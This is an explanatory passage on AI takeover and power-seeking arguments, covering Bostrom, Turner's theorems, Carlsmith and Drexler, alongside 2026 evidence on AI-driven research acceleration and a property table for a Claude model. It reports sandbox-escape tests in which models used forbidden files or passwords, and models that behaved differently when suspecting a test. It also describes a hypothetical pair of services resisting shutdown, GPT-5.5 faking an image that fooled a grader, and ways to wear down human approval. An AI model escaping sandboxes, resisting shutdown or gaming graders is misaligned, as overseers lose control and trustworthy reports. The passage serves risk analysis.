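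The forecast depends almost entirely on recalcitrance, but Bostrom gives no unit for measuring it. He gives none for intelligence either, so someone could replace I with its logarithm and turn the exponential curve into a straight line without changing the machine. Forecasts for listed tasks avoid this problem because their dates don't depend on the scale.

### Judging recalcitrance task by task

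Benthall's solution is to stop asking how recalcitrant intelligence is and to ask about particular tasks. He chooses prediction because so many other skills use it. A hacker has to predict how a network will respond, for example, and a manipulator has to predict how a person will. He represents a predicting system with Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) ÷ P(D)

The system starts with a prior, P(H), which is how probable it considers a hypothesis before seeing the data. It then updates that probability in the light of the data D. There are four ways to predict better:

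- **Accuracy.** The system can calculate the update more exactly, but it cannot do better than an exact calculation.
- **Speed.** It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- **Prior.** It would do better with a better prior, but by definition it has no data from which to choose one.
- **Data.** It can collect more informative data, but for this it has to interact with the world.

Benthall concludes that an AI could not cause an intelligence explosion just by rewriting its own algorithms. It would need hardware and data from outside, so he thinks people who regulate computing hardware and data storage may matter more to the future of AI than people who design algorithms.

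The method is sound, but Benthall's conclusion goes further than it allows. We can't infer from the existence of a limit how far away it is. Anthropic measured how much its models could speed up the code in a small AI experiment. According to figures quoted by the blog skybrian, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Such code must have a maximum speed, but people had left it well short of that maximum.

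The point about priors also has a gap. An AI that designs its successor can try ten designs, each with different built-in expectations, and keep the one that learns best. Benthall could reasonably classify the results of those trials as data. But then the prior no longer blocks improvement, which depends instead on how hard data is to get, and his table lists that as unknown.

An AI system might improve explosively at programming but slowly at politics. In programming and mathematics, a computer can check many answers, so an AI can produce large amounts of practice material inside a data centre. But to learn whether a drug works, or what would persuade a government to hand over a power station, it needs contact with patients or officials.

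Improving one step of AI development may also do little to speed up the whole process. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that Google's AlphaEvolve system made a piece of code used in training Gemini 23% faster, but that this cut Gemini's training time by only about 1%. The code therefore took up roughly 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

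### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy recorded a sceptical argument that developers improve AI mostly by adding data, which "doesn't seem like a recipe for recursive self-improvement". That argument is less convincing now, because AI does much of the work of AI companies. But "recursive self-improvement" can mean either that AI helps people to build the next AI or that an AI designs its successor with no human help. The evidence from 2026 concerns AI that helps people.

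Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured. The figure describes who does the work, not how fast it goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also collaborated on most of the remaining work.

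Measurements of the resulting models are more direct evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

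METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that share very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that share is right, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI. METR also noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it would risk giving others a road map for going faster.

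AI progress has also sped up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a 90% acceleration starting in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. A new training method can therefore produce an acceleration about as large as the one at Anthropic, and anyone who attributes an acceleration to AI research assistants has to rule out that explanation.

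In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported a much larger effect on their own work, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Faster staff also would not speed up progress by the same factor, because experiments still need computing time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the rate of progress.

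Google DeepMind's October safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon found no significant speed-up of AI research as a whole. The Russian news article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human edits. It also reports that an internal index based on 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. This 30% increase in the rate was not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with either no speed-up or a moderate one.

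In late November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed its faster releases and better models to advances in recursive self-improvement, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He may have had newer evidence, since Google released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon. But unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that the interview included no figure for the effect, so his statement adds little to the October measurements.

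This is good evidence that AI's own contribution, the αI in Bostrom's model, is no longer negligible, at least at Anthropic. It is not yet evidence that recalcitrance is constant, because one doubling of the rate fits both an explosion and growth that soon levels off. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months but said it was not confident in that conclusion. To tell an explosion from a plateau, an analyst can watch whether the rate keeps rising as AI takes over more of the work.

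### Orthogonality

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's scoring rule, the same search that found the best moves will find the worst ones, with no loss of skill.

The thesis is only about what is possible, so it counters the expectation that a sufficiently intelligent machine will automatically become good, but it does not show that bad goals are likely. Language models learn their skills and much of their sense of right and wrong from the same text, so the two could be closely linked in practice even if they are separable in principle. But understanding what people value is different from caring about it, since a skilled fraudster can understand a victim's wishes very well without caring about them.

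None of this requires superintelligence. If Agent K can pursue a harmless instruction and a harmful one equally well, orthogonality already holds for the tasks it does.

### Instrumental convergence

The instrumental convergence thesis conflates several claims of different strength, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve most goals. A stronger claim is that agents are likely to pursue power. The strongest, which the argument for catastrophe needs, is that they would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

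Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the law. Similarly, an extra server might help Agent K finish a job sooner, but whether it takes one without permission depends on what else its training has led it to value. Taking enough servers to defeat any attempt to stop it would be a much bigger step.

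*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known formal support for the thesis. It models an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

Suppose an agent must end up permanently in one of three states (shutdown, room A or room B) and cares only about its long-run average reward. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states. Shutdown is best in only two of them, when it gets the 3. With 1,000 rooms and a different reward for every state, shutdown would be best in only 1 of every 1,001 assignments.

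The theorems generalise this example. If one set of outcomes contains a copy of another set under different labels, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

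V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R is the reward for being in s. E is the average over possible reward functions, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If every reward is a random number from 0 to 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move for good to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

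The agent in these theorems does not have to be superintelligent. One of the paper's examples is Pac-Man, where most reward functions favour staying alive because a player who survives can still reach thousands of other outcomes. The agent does need an optimal policy, which trained systems rarely have in complex environments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, relaxes this assumption by extending the result to a wide range of decision procedures that a designer could redirect towards different outcomes by changing their settings.

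Both papers still count possible goals or settings without showing which ones training would produce. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad illustrates the problem with a person who could help an old lady cross the street or rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but this does not mean that a decent person could easily have become a robber.

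He also shows that the count depends on how the designer sets up the model. Suppose the designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent harmlessly counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A defender can reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown. If so, the number of states is not a reliable guide to what agents will do.

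Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents. The theorems therefore support the claim that staying switched on is useful for most goals, but they do not establish that a trained agent would fight to stay on, let alone disempower humanity.

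The way companies train agents gives a more specific reason for concern than counting the goals an agent might have. Developers reward agents for finishing long jobs despite obstacles, and a stop order is one such obstacle. Whether an agent learns to treat stop orders differently from other obstacles depends on its training.

### Unreliable training

Training can go wrong when developers reward the wrong thing. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Training can also go wrong when the reward is right but the agent learns a different goal that also earns it. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys too, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

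Thorstad doubts that such failures would become catastrophes, because the systems involved were simple and language models understand instructions far better. He asked GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It suggested sensible strategies, and when he proposed giving everyone tumours to speed up research, it rejected the idea on moral grounds.

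The exchange is good evidence that the model understood the instruction, but weaker evidence about its disposition, because answering a question about an imaginary situation is different from working for hours on a task that rewards a forbidden shortcut. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after the Hugging Face hack. Such behaviour falls far short of disempowering humanity, but the models involved were far more sophisticated than an agent with a bucket on its head. The premise that training is unreliable is therefore well supported, but the size of the resulting errors is still disputed.

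### Carlsmith's translation

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has rewritten the whole argument without using superintelligence. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, replaces it with three properties:

- **Advanced capability** means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political strategy or persuasion.
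- **Agentic planning** means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness** means that the model of the world is good enough to represent what gaining or losing power would lead to.

A system can have one property without the others. AlphaGo plans, but it models only the Go board, so it has no strategic awareness. A language model that writes a business plan on request is an agentic planner only if it writes the plan to promote an objective of its own. Carlsmith does not require the system to maximise anything, to have simple or permanent goals, or to be able to modify itself. The system can also consist of many smaller systems, so Drexler's objection to treating AI as a single being does not apply.

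Carlsmith then argues in six steps, each conditional on the ones before. (1) By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties. (2) There will be strong incentives to build them. (3) Safe versions will be much harder to build than versions that seek power but look attractive enough to use. (4) Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do great damage (he suggests more than $1 trillion). (5) This power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. (6) That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

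Carlsmith put the probability of the first step at about 65% and of the whole argument at about 5%, which leaves roughly 8% for the other five steps together if the first is true. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. These are personal judgements, but because the argument is split into steps, a reader can change one number and see the effect on the total. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates the premises further by matching his steps to claims about misalignment and power-seeking that researchers can investigate one at a time.

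Carlsmith admits that his standard for advanced capability is imprecise, and he names muddled abstractions about agency as one of the most likely ways arguments like his could mislead. Still, the properties he describes are easier to investigate than superintelligence. For example, an analyst can ask Agent K what would happen if it had more computing power, then check whether it uses the answer when it plans.

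Rapid self-improvement is the premise that matters least after the translation. The evidence for it has strengthened in 2026, but Carlsmith's argument does not depend on it, because companies could build dangerous systems gradually. But some other parts of the case are weaker without it. Slow progress would give people more chances to notice and correct smaller failures, so the claim that humanity gets only one attempt would need separate support.

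Orthogonality is easy to defend, but only as a claim about what is possible. The claim that training is unreliable is also defensible, and it matters more to the argument because it gives a reason to expect bad goals in practice. Instrumental convergence is defensible as the claim that power is useful to planners with many different goals, but it is less well supported as a prediction that most of them would seek power without limit.

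The premise that AI could overpower humanity changes most. In the original argument it seems to follow from the word "superintelligence", and defenders often compare humans with chimpanzees, whose fate depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith calls the comparison suggestive but far from airtight, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice yet have never controlled the fate of mice. He worries instead because a power-seeking system would resist attempts to correct it, unlike contamination from a nuclear accident, which is only hard to clean up.

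Yudkowsky and Soares think one can predict, without knowing how it would happen, that humanity would lose a contest with a superintelligence. In Carlsmith's version, one has to argue that an AI system's particular abilities would be enough to overcome the people, institutions and other AI systems that would oppose it. Whether they would be enough depends partly on how much access people have already given the system.

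## Describing a system by its measurable properties

Anyone who argues that a particular AI system could or could not overpower its opponents needs a description of the system. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is the fullest attempt to describe very capable AI without assuming a single superintelligent agent. It treats intelligence as a resource and starts from how developers produce AI systems, what tasks the systems perform and what they make possible.

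### Drexler's services model

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that an AI system performs for a person or another system. One of his examples is translation, a task that ends once the system has returned the text in another language. To translate well, the system may need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, and Drexler accepts that it could have superintelligent-level knowledge of the world. But training for quality and efficiency would direct all of that knowledge at the text, and staying switched on afterwards would not improve the translation.

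Drexler supports this with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, then a highly intelligent system can have a goal with a deadline and a budget. Survival and extra resources are valuable mainly to a system whose goals have no such limits, so instrumental convergence would not apply to every capable AI.

He applies the same approach to self-improvement. AI can gradually take over human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do. One system might propose designs, another prepare training data and a third run tests, while engineers decide which results to use. The research would speed up even if no system changed itself.

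Agents are one product among others in this model. One customer might order an agent that manages a warehouse, while another orders translations. Drexler argued that agents had no natural role in developing general capabilities and would add no unique value to a full range of services. He warned in his report that the services could help people build dangerous agents, empower bad actors and supply addictive applications. But he expected highly capable services to come first, so that AI-based security would already exist when somebody built a dangerous agent.

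After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, Drexler revised parts of his model. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that general agents looked easier to build than he had thought and that developers would probably build them, but he still knew of no persuasive argument that they were more valuable.

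Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares a well-designed AI system to a large organisation. Several AI models propose competing plans, people choose between them, specialised systems carry out limited tasks with fixed budgets, and other systems monitor the results. Drexler thinks collusion would be difficult because the critics and competitors have opposed roles. The sympathetic forum post *how and why to read drexler on ai* explains that he is describing what people could build, without quite predicting or recommending it. Events therefore cannot refute most of his account, but they can count against his claim that agents add little value.

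### The case for agents

The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen distinguishes tool AIs, which only supply information, from agent AIs, which act on their own. A tool has to wait for a person to approve and carry out each action. If it proposes 1,000 steps a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking one day's steps takes 33 hours. Branwen also expects agents to become more intelligent, because they can choose what to look up or which experiment to run and then learn from the result.

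A tool could also lead to an agent without anyone planning it. *Tools want to become agents*, an older forum post, describes asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the AI itself, so the best plan may be to put the AI in charge of the work. Even if the person who asked refuses, a competitor might go ahead with such a plan.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers cannot get docile tools just by wanting them. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, and that companies are trying to build agents anyway because customers want them.

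Critics can accept all this and still agree with Drexler about the order of events. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who discussed the model with Drexler, was sceptical of many of his conclusions but thought that AI services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs before any single superhuman system existed.

A different objection is that a collection of services can behave like an agent even if none of them is one. Suppose that Agent K's maker replaces it with two services, one that restarts any job that stops unexpectedly and one that rents servers when the existing ones are unavailable. The maker then stops a job and shuts down its server. If the restarting service has no record that the maker ordered this, it treats the stop as a fault and restarts the job on a new server that the other service rents. Together the services resist shutdown, although each has done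 only its own task.

Drexler replies that a group of agents need not act like one agent with a single consistent goal. Suppose three agents vote on plans A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group has no consistent ranking. He is right, but the three services did not need a consistent ranking to keep the job running. Drexler himself expects some systems to develop "tropisms", a word for how plants grow towards light without intending to. For example, if companies keep whichever services customers find hardest to remove, services in general will become harder to remove. He leaves the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour to further study.

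### Agents and teams in 2026

Branwen's economic prediction has held up better than Drexler's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for its most capable generally available model, advertises an agent that can work for days on loosely defined engineering problems and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are copies or other models that do parts of the job. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, and that more than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days and produced one that worked.

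These teams work more like Drexler's model. A lead agent divides a large job into smaller ones, much as his organisations would. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that 1,000 agents took 30 hours to convert an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The job had a definite end, and a computer could check the result.

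Giving agents opposed roles also helps. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, and its organisers found that agents overrated their own work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how they added a second agent to criticise each result as a demanding client would. The first agent revised the work until the critic approved it or the money ran out, and the results improved.

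However, the same model can fill every role in such a team, so the critic may miss the worker's mistakes. People also make fewer of the choices than Drexler recommends. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* describes how the business professor Ethan Mollick asked an earlier version of Fable to build a travel-time map. The model started cheaper subagents on its own and made hundreds of small decisions, few of which Mollick could follow.

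Whether a service is bounded also depends on its instructions. Drexler writes that optimisation means minimising the use of resources. A commenter on the forum post about his work objects that a salesman wants to sell as many goods as possible. Drexler's description fits "translate this text as cheaply as you can" but not "sell as much as you can", because extra resources would always help with selling more. The words "service" and "agent" don't show which kind of instruction a system has, so an analyst should record its actual limits on time, money and scope.

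### Nine properties to record

A description useful for risk analysis covers the model and the setup around it. The table gives one practical measure of each property and the main defect of that measure.

| Property | Measure | Main defect |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities by task | Share of realistic projects done to a professional standard | Expensive to grade, and valid only for the setup tested |
| Length of task completed unaided | Time horizon, the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time | Assumes that what takes people longer is harder for AI |
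| Training method | The developer's published account | Developers disclose little |
| Dispositions | Rate of forbidden actions in staged tests | The model may behave differently when it detects a test |
| Tools and permissions | Inventory of accounts, passwords and allowed actions | Goes out of date, and misses indirect routes |
| Memory | Amount of text the model can take in at once, plus any files it can write and reread | Size does not show what the system will use |
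| Number of copies | Copies running at once, and how many one job can start | Does not show whether the copies communicate |
| Speed | Time per finished task | Varies with the task and the price paid |
| Human checks | Share of deliberately planted faults that reviewers catch, and how quickly | Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones |

The properties interact, so analysts need to record them together. If Agent K breaks a rule in only one job out of 10,000, but its 40,000 copies each do ten jobs a day, together they break the rule about 40 times a day. Making each copy twice as fast could double that number without changing Agent K's disposition.

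Time horizons need the most explanation. Testers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the AI on the same tasks, and fit a curve to its success rate. One simple form is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the system succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks but only 20% of 32-hour tasks. Its success rate reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person less than five minutes. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't justify leaving the system unsupervised for a working day.

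The method also fails if success rates do not fall with task length. The Center for AI Safety tried it on the Remote Labor Index and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Systems took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. So a time horizon measured on software tasks is a poor guide to remote work in general.

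### Uneven results in late 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Besides converting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the model solved two open problems involving black holes, according to Business Today. Yet Anthropic reports that the model scored only 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, meaning that its work was worse than a paid freelancer's on most projects. These projects include fairly ordinary jobs, such as drawing a floor plan or animating an advertisement for a tree-care company.

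Part of the explanation is that a computer can check each step of a proof, so a system can discard its failures at once. No program can check as reliably whether a client would accept an animation. A task's difficulty for people is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty for AI.

The Fermat and freelance results also come from different systems. For the Fermat proof, 1,000 agents worked on one job whose result a computer could check. On the Remote Labor Index, an agent works on a client's project without a human partner. If Fable 5.2 had worked with an experienced animator, the team might have satisfied many more clients, but the index was not designed to measure that.

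The best score on the index was 2.5% when it was introduced in October 2025, so 41.3% is a very large rise in little more than a year. Because the index has only 240 projects, that score has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Some of the earlier rise also came from improvements in how the models were run. When Fable 5 reached 15.8%, the Center for AI Safety was running the agents with stronger software than before. It allowed each project up to 24 hours and gave Fable 5 a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it cost more to run.

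### How the setup changes the score

ARC-AGI-3 gives a clear example of a score that depends on the whole system, not just the model. The test puts an AI in unfamiliar, game-like environments without telling it the rules. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to the test organisers' results, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

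Both of Astra's scores are valid, but they have different uses. The standard setup is better for comparing models because it is the same for each one. The adapted score is often more relevant to a risk analysis, because a company or a criminal who wants a result will also adapt the setup. A test with little adaptation shows that a system can do at least that well, but it is weak evidence that the model could do no better.

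Safeguards cause a similar difficulty, because an older Anthropic model may answer when Fable's filters block a request about cybersecurity or biology. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, found that these substitutes produced about 4% of the output when it tested Fable 5.1. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when testers accepted the substitute's answers, but dropped significantly when they counted refusals as failures.

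Testers can also leave out the blocked tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) covers a comparison on the test Agents' Last Exam, where Astra's score came from all 122 tasks and Fable 5.2's from the 113 that did not use a substitute. Counting the other nine as zero would lower Fable's score by about 7%, for example from 50 to 46. An analyst who wants to know what the public product can do should include the substitutes. But to find out what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model, testers have to remove the filters.

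A system's score also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a project has ten requirements and a system meets each of them 92% of the time, independently. It gets 92% under a rule that gives partial credit, but 43% under one that accepts only complete work. Readers comparing scores from two tests need to check which rule each uses.

Even a fair score may not predict useful work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, list several reasons. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty by what earlier AI could do instead of by human performance and prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. The three work at Epoch AI and gave models some of its regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65% of the available marks. Hong (2026), in *How good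 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested six models, including the two that led Epoch's general capability index, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Realistic tests are hard to grade automatically. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older models. It then passed far too many projects by newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when human judges passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the separate 3D model would have noticed. The AI judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so it can show which system is better but not how good either one is.

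### An example: Claude Fable 5.2

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model. Fable has stricter safeguards and is available to the public, while Mythos is for approved users. The next version, 5.2, has the same arrangement.

The table draws on Anthropic's product page for version 5.2. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) add details of the system's training and testing. The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks* gives the size of its memory. The entry on training relies partly on *Behold Mythos!*, an article about Fable 5.

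| Property | Claude Fable 5.2 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities by task | 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, 49.1% on a coding test and 51.4% on a test of business workflows | Anthropic |
| Length of task completed unaided | Days of engineering work; an early version solved most of a set of research tasks representing about a month of academic work | Anthropic; *Fable and Mythos 5.2* |
| Training method | Largely undisclosed for Fable 5, with no meaningful change in the card's summary since | *Behold Mythos!*; *Fable and Mythos 5.2* |
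| Dispositions | Mythos 5.2 used forbidden files or passwords in 3.1% of test scenarios | Help Net Security |
| Tools and permissions | Depend on the customer; filters redirect many cybersecurity and biology requests | Anthropic |
| Memory | One million tokens (units of text) at once | The News International |
| Number of copies | More than 1,000 subagents on one job; no total for all customers | Anthropic |
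| Speed | Up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1; an optional fast mode is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price | Business Today |
| Human checks | Three outside organisations tested the model before release; review of its daily work depends on the customer | Help Net Security |

The entry on dispositions is the most encouraging and the hardest to interpret. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, which it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. That drop is far too large to be chance. (The difference between Mythos 5.2 and another recent model, Opus 5.5, at 3.3%, could easily be.)

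But Help Net Security also reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Training may have taught the model to respect the limits of a sandbox, or to respect them only when a situation looks like a test. Either would lower the measured rate. Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes behaviour in real use harder to predict, and it also relies on other evidence, such as records of how its own staff use the models. The 3.1% rate is also not an estimate of how often Fable 5.2 breaks rules in ordinary work, where most tasks have a permitted solution.

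The entry on task length has another weakness. METR, one of the outside testers, examined an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR thought that even this version probably could not fully automate the company's research, but was uncertain. The result about a month of academic work, which came from Anthropic's own benchmark, is good evidence of what Anthropic can build but may overstate the abilities of the version customers have bought.

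So little is published about training that outsiders have to infer from the model's behaviour whether developers rewarded it for getting past obstacles, and whether they made an exception for orders to stop. Anthropic could publish these details, but it could not complete the entries that depend on how customers use the model. One firm might give Fable 5.2 a copy of its code and have an engineer approve every change. Another might let it alter live software overnight and start as many subagents as it needs. An analyst would have to describe these deployments as two different systems, even though they share a model and a system card.

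## Separating what a system can do from the power it is given

Two customers can give the same model very different amounts of power. Narayanan and Kapoor base their analysis in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) on this difference between capability and power. They argue that a rise in capability changes little by itself. It leads to power only after people have used it to build products, come to rely on those products and reorganised institutions around them, and people can set limits at each step.

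Some readers have misunderstood what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by calling AI "normal". *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, explains that they only want people to treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. They compare it with electricity and expect it to transform society over decades. They don't assume that capabilities will stop rising, so they think neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their forecast of slow change. Benchmark scores therefore can't settle whether the forecast is right, because it depends on what people do with AI.

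### From a method to changed institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to social effect into four stages. The examples below come from *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk Narayanan gave at a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Large language models | Computing hardware, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
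| Product | An AI code editor | Costly errors in real use, and knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Early use | People making simple apps with AI | The time people take to learn and to change their habits |
| Institutional change | Software tailored closely to each person | Laws, professional rules and the structure of firms |

A learning method that works can still take a long time to become a product. AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data, but they needed more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people.

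Early use can be wide but shallow. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

Institutional change is slower still. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity statistics. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

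Suppose the four stages take 1, 2, 3 and 10 years, one after another. An AI that could invent new methods instantly would cut the total from 16 years to 15. Real stages overlap, but this is roughly why Narayanan and Kapoor don't treat rapid self-improvement as decisive. They do concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves rapid self-improvement.

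### Tools, deployment and limits outside the system

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is more useful to compare AI with people who use AI than to ask, as people usually do, whether AI will surpass humans. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because of their better knowledge and tools. So an AI that beats an unaided person at some task has not necessarily gained power over people, who can use the same AI.

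This works only if the person still contributes something. The two authors accept that a human partner in chess can hardly do better than defer to the program, but they expect few real tasks to be like chess. The comparison also assumes that the tools will not work against the person. If Agent K hides jobs, a second copy may do the same, so Agent K's maker would need a different tool to look for the hidden jobs.

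Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. A system has to do well at less important decisions before a company lets it make important ones. They imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and tries to steal them. Its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

But AI companies let their own staff use their strongest models before selling access to them, so a model can have access to valuable code and computers while it is still in development. The claim is sound if "deployment" includes this internal use, but then a risk analysis has to start well before a product's release.

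The most important claim is that many limits on a system's power lie outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a better drug-discovery program does not shorten the time patients must take a drug before its side effects appear.

However, a system may be able to change or remove a limit that lies outside it, so an analyst needs to ask what keeps each limit in place.

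| Limit on Agent K | What keeps it in place | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| It can't use more servers than exist | The supply of hardware | New factories |
| It can't open the payments system | Access-control software | A flaw that Agent K finds |
| It needs approval for each change | An engineer's attention | Persuasion, fatigue or a manager in a hurry |

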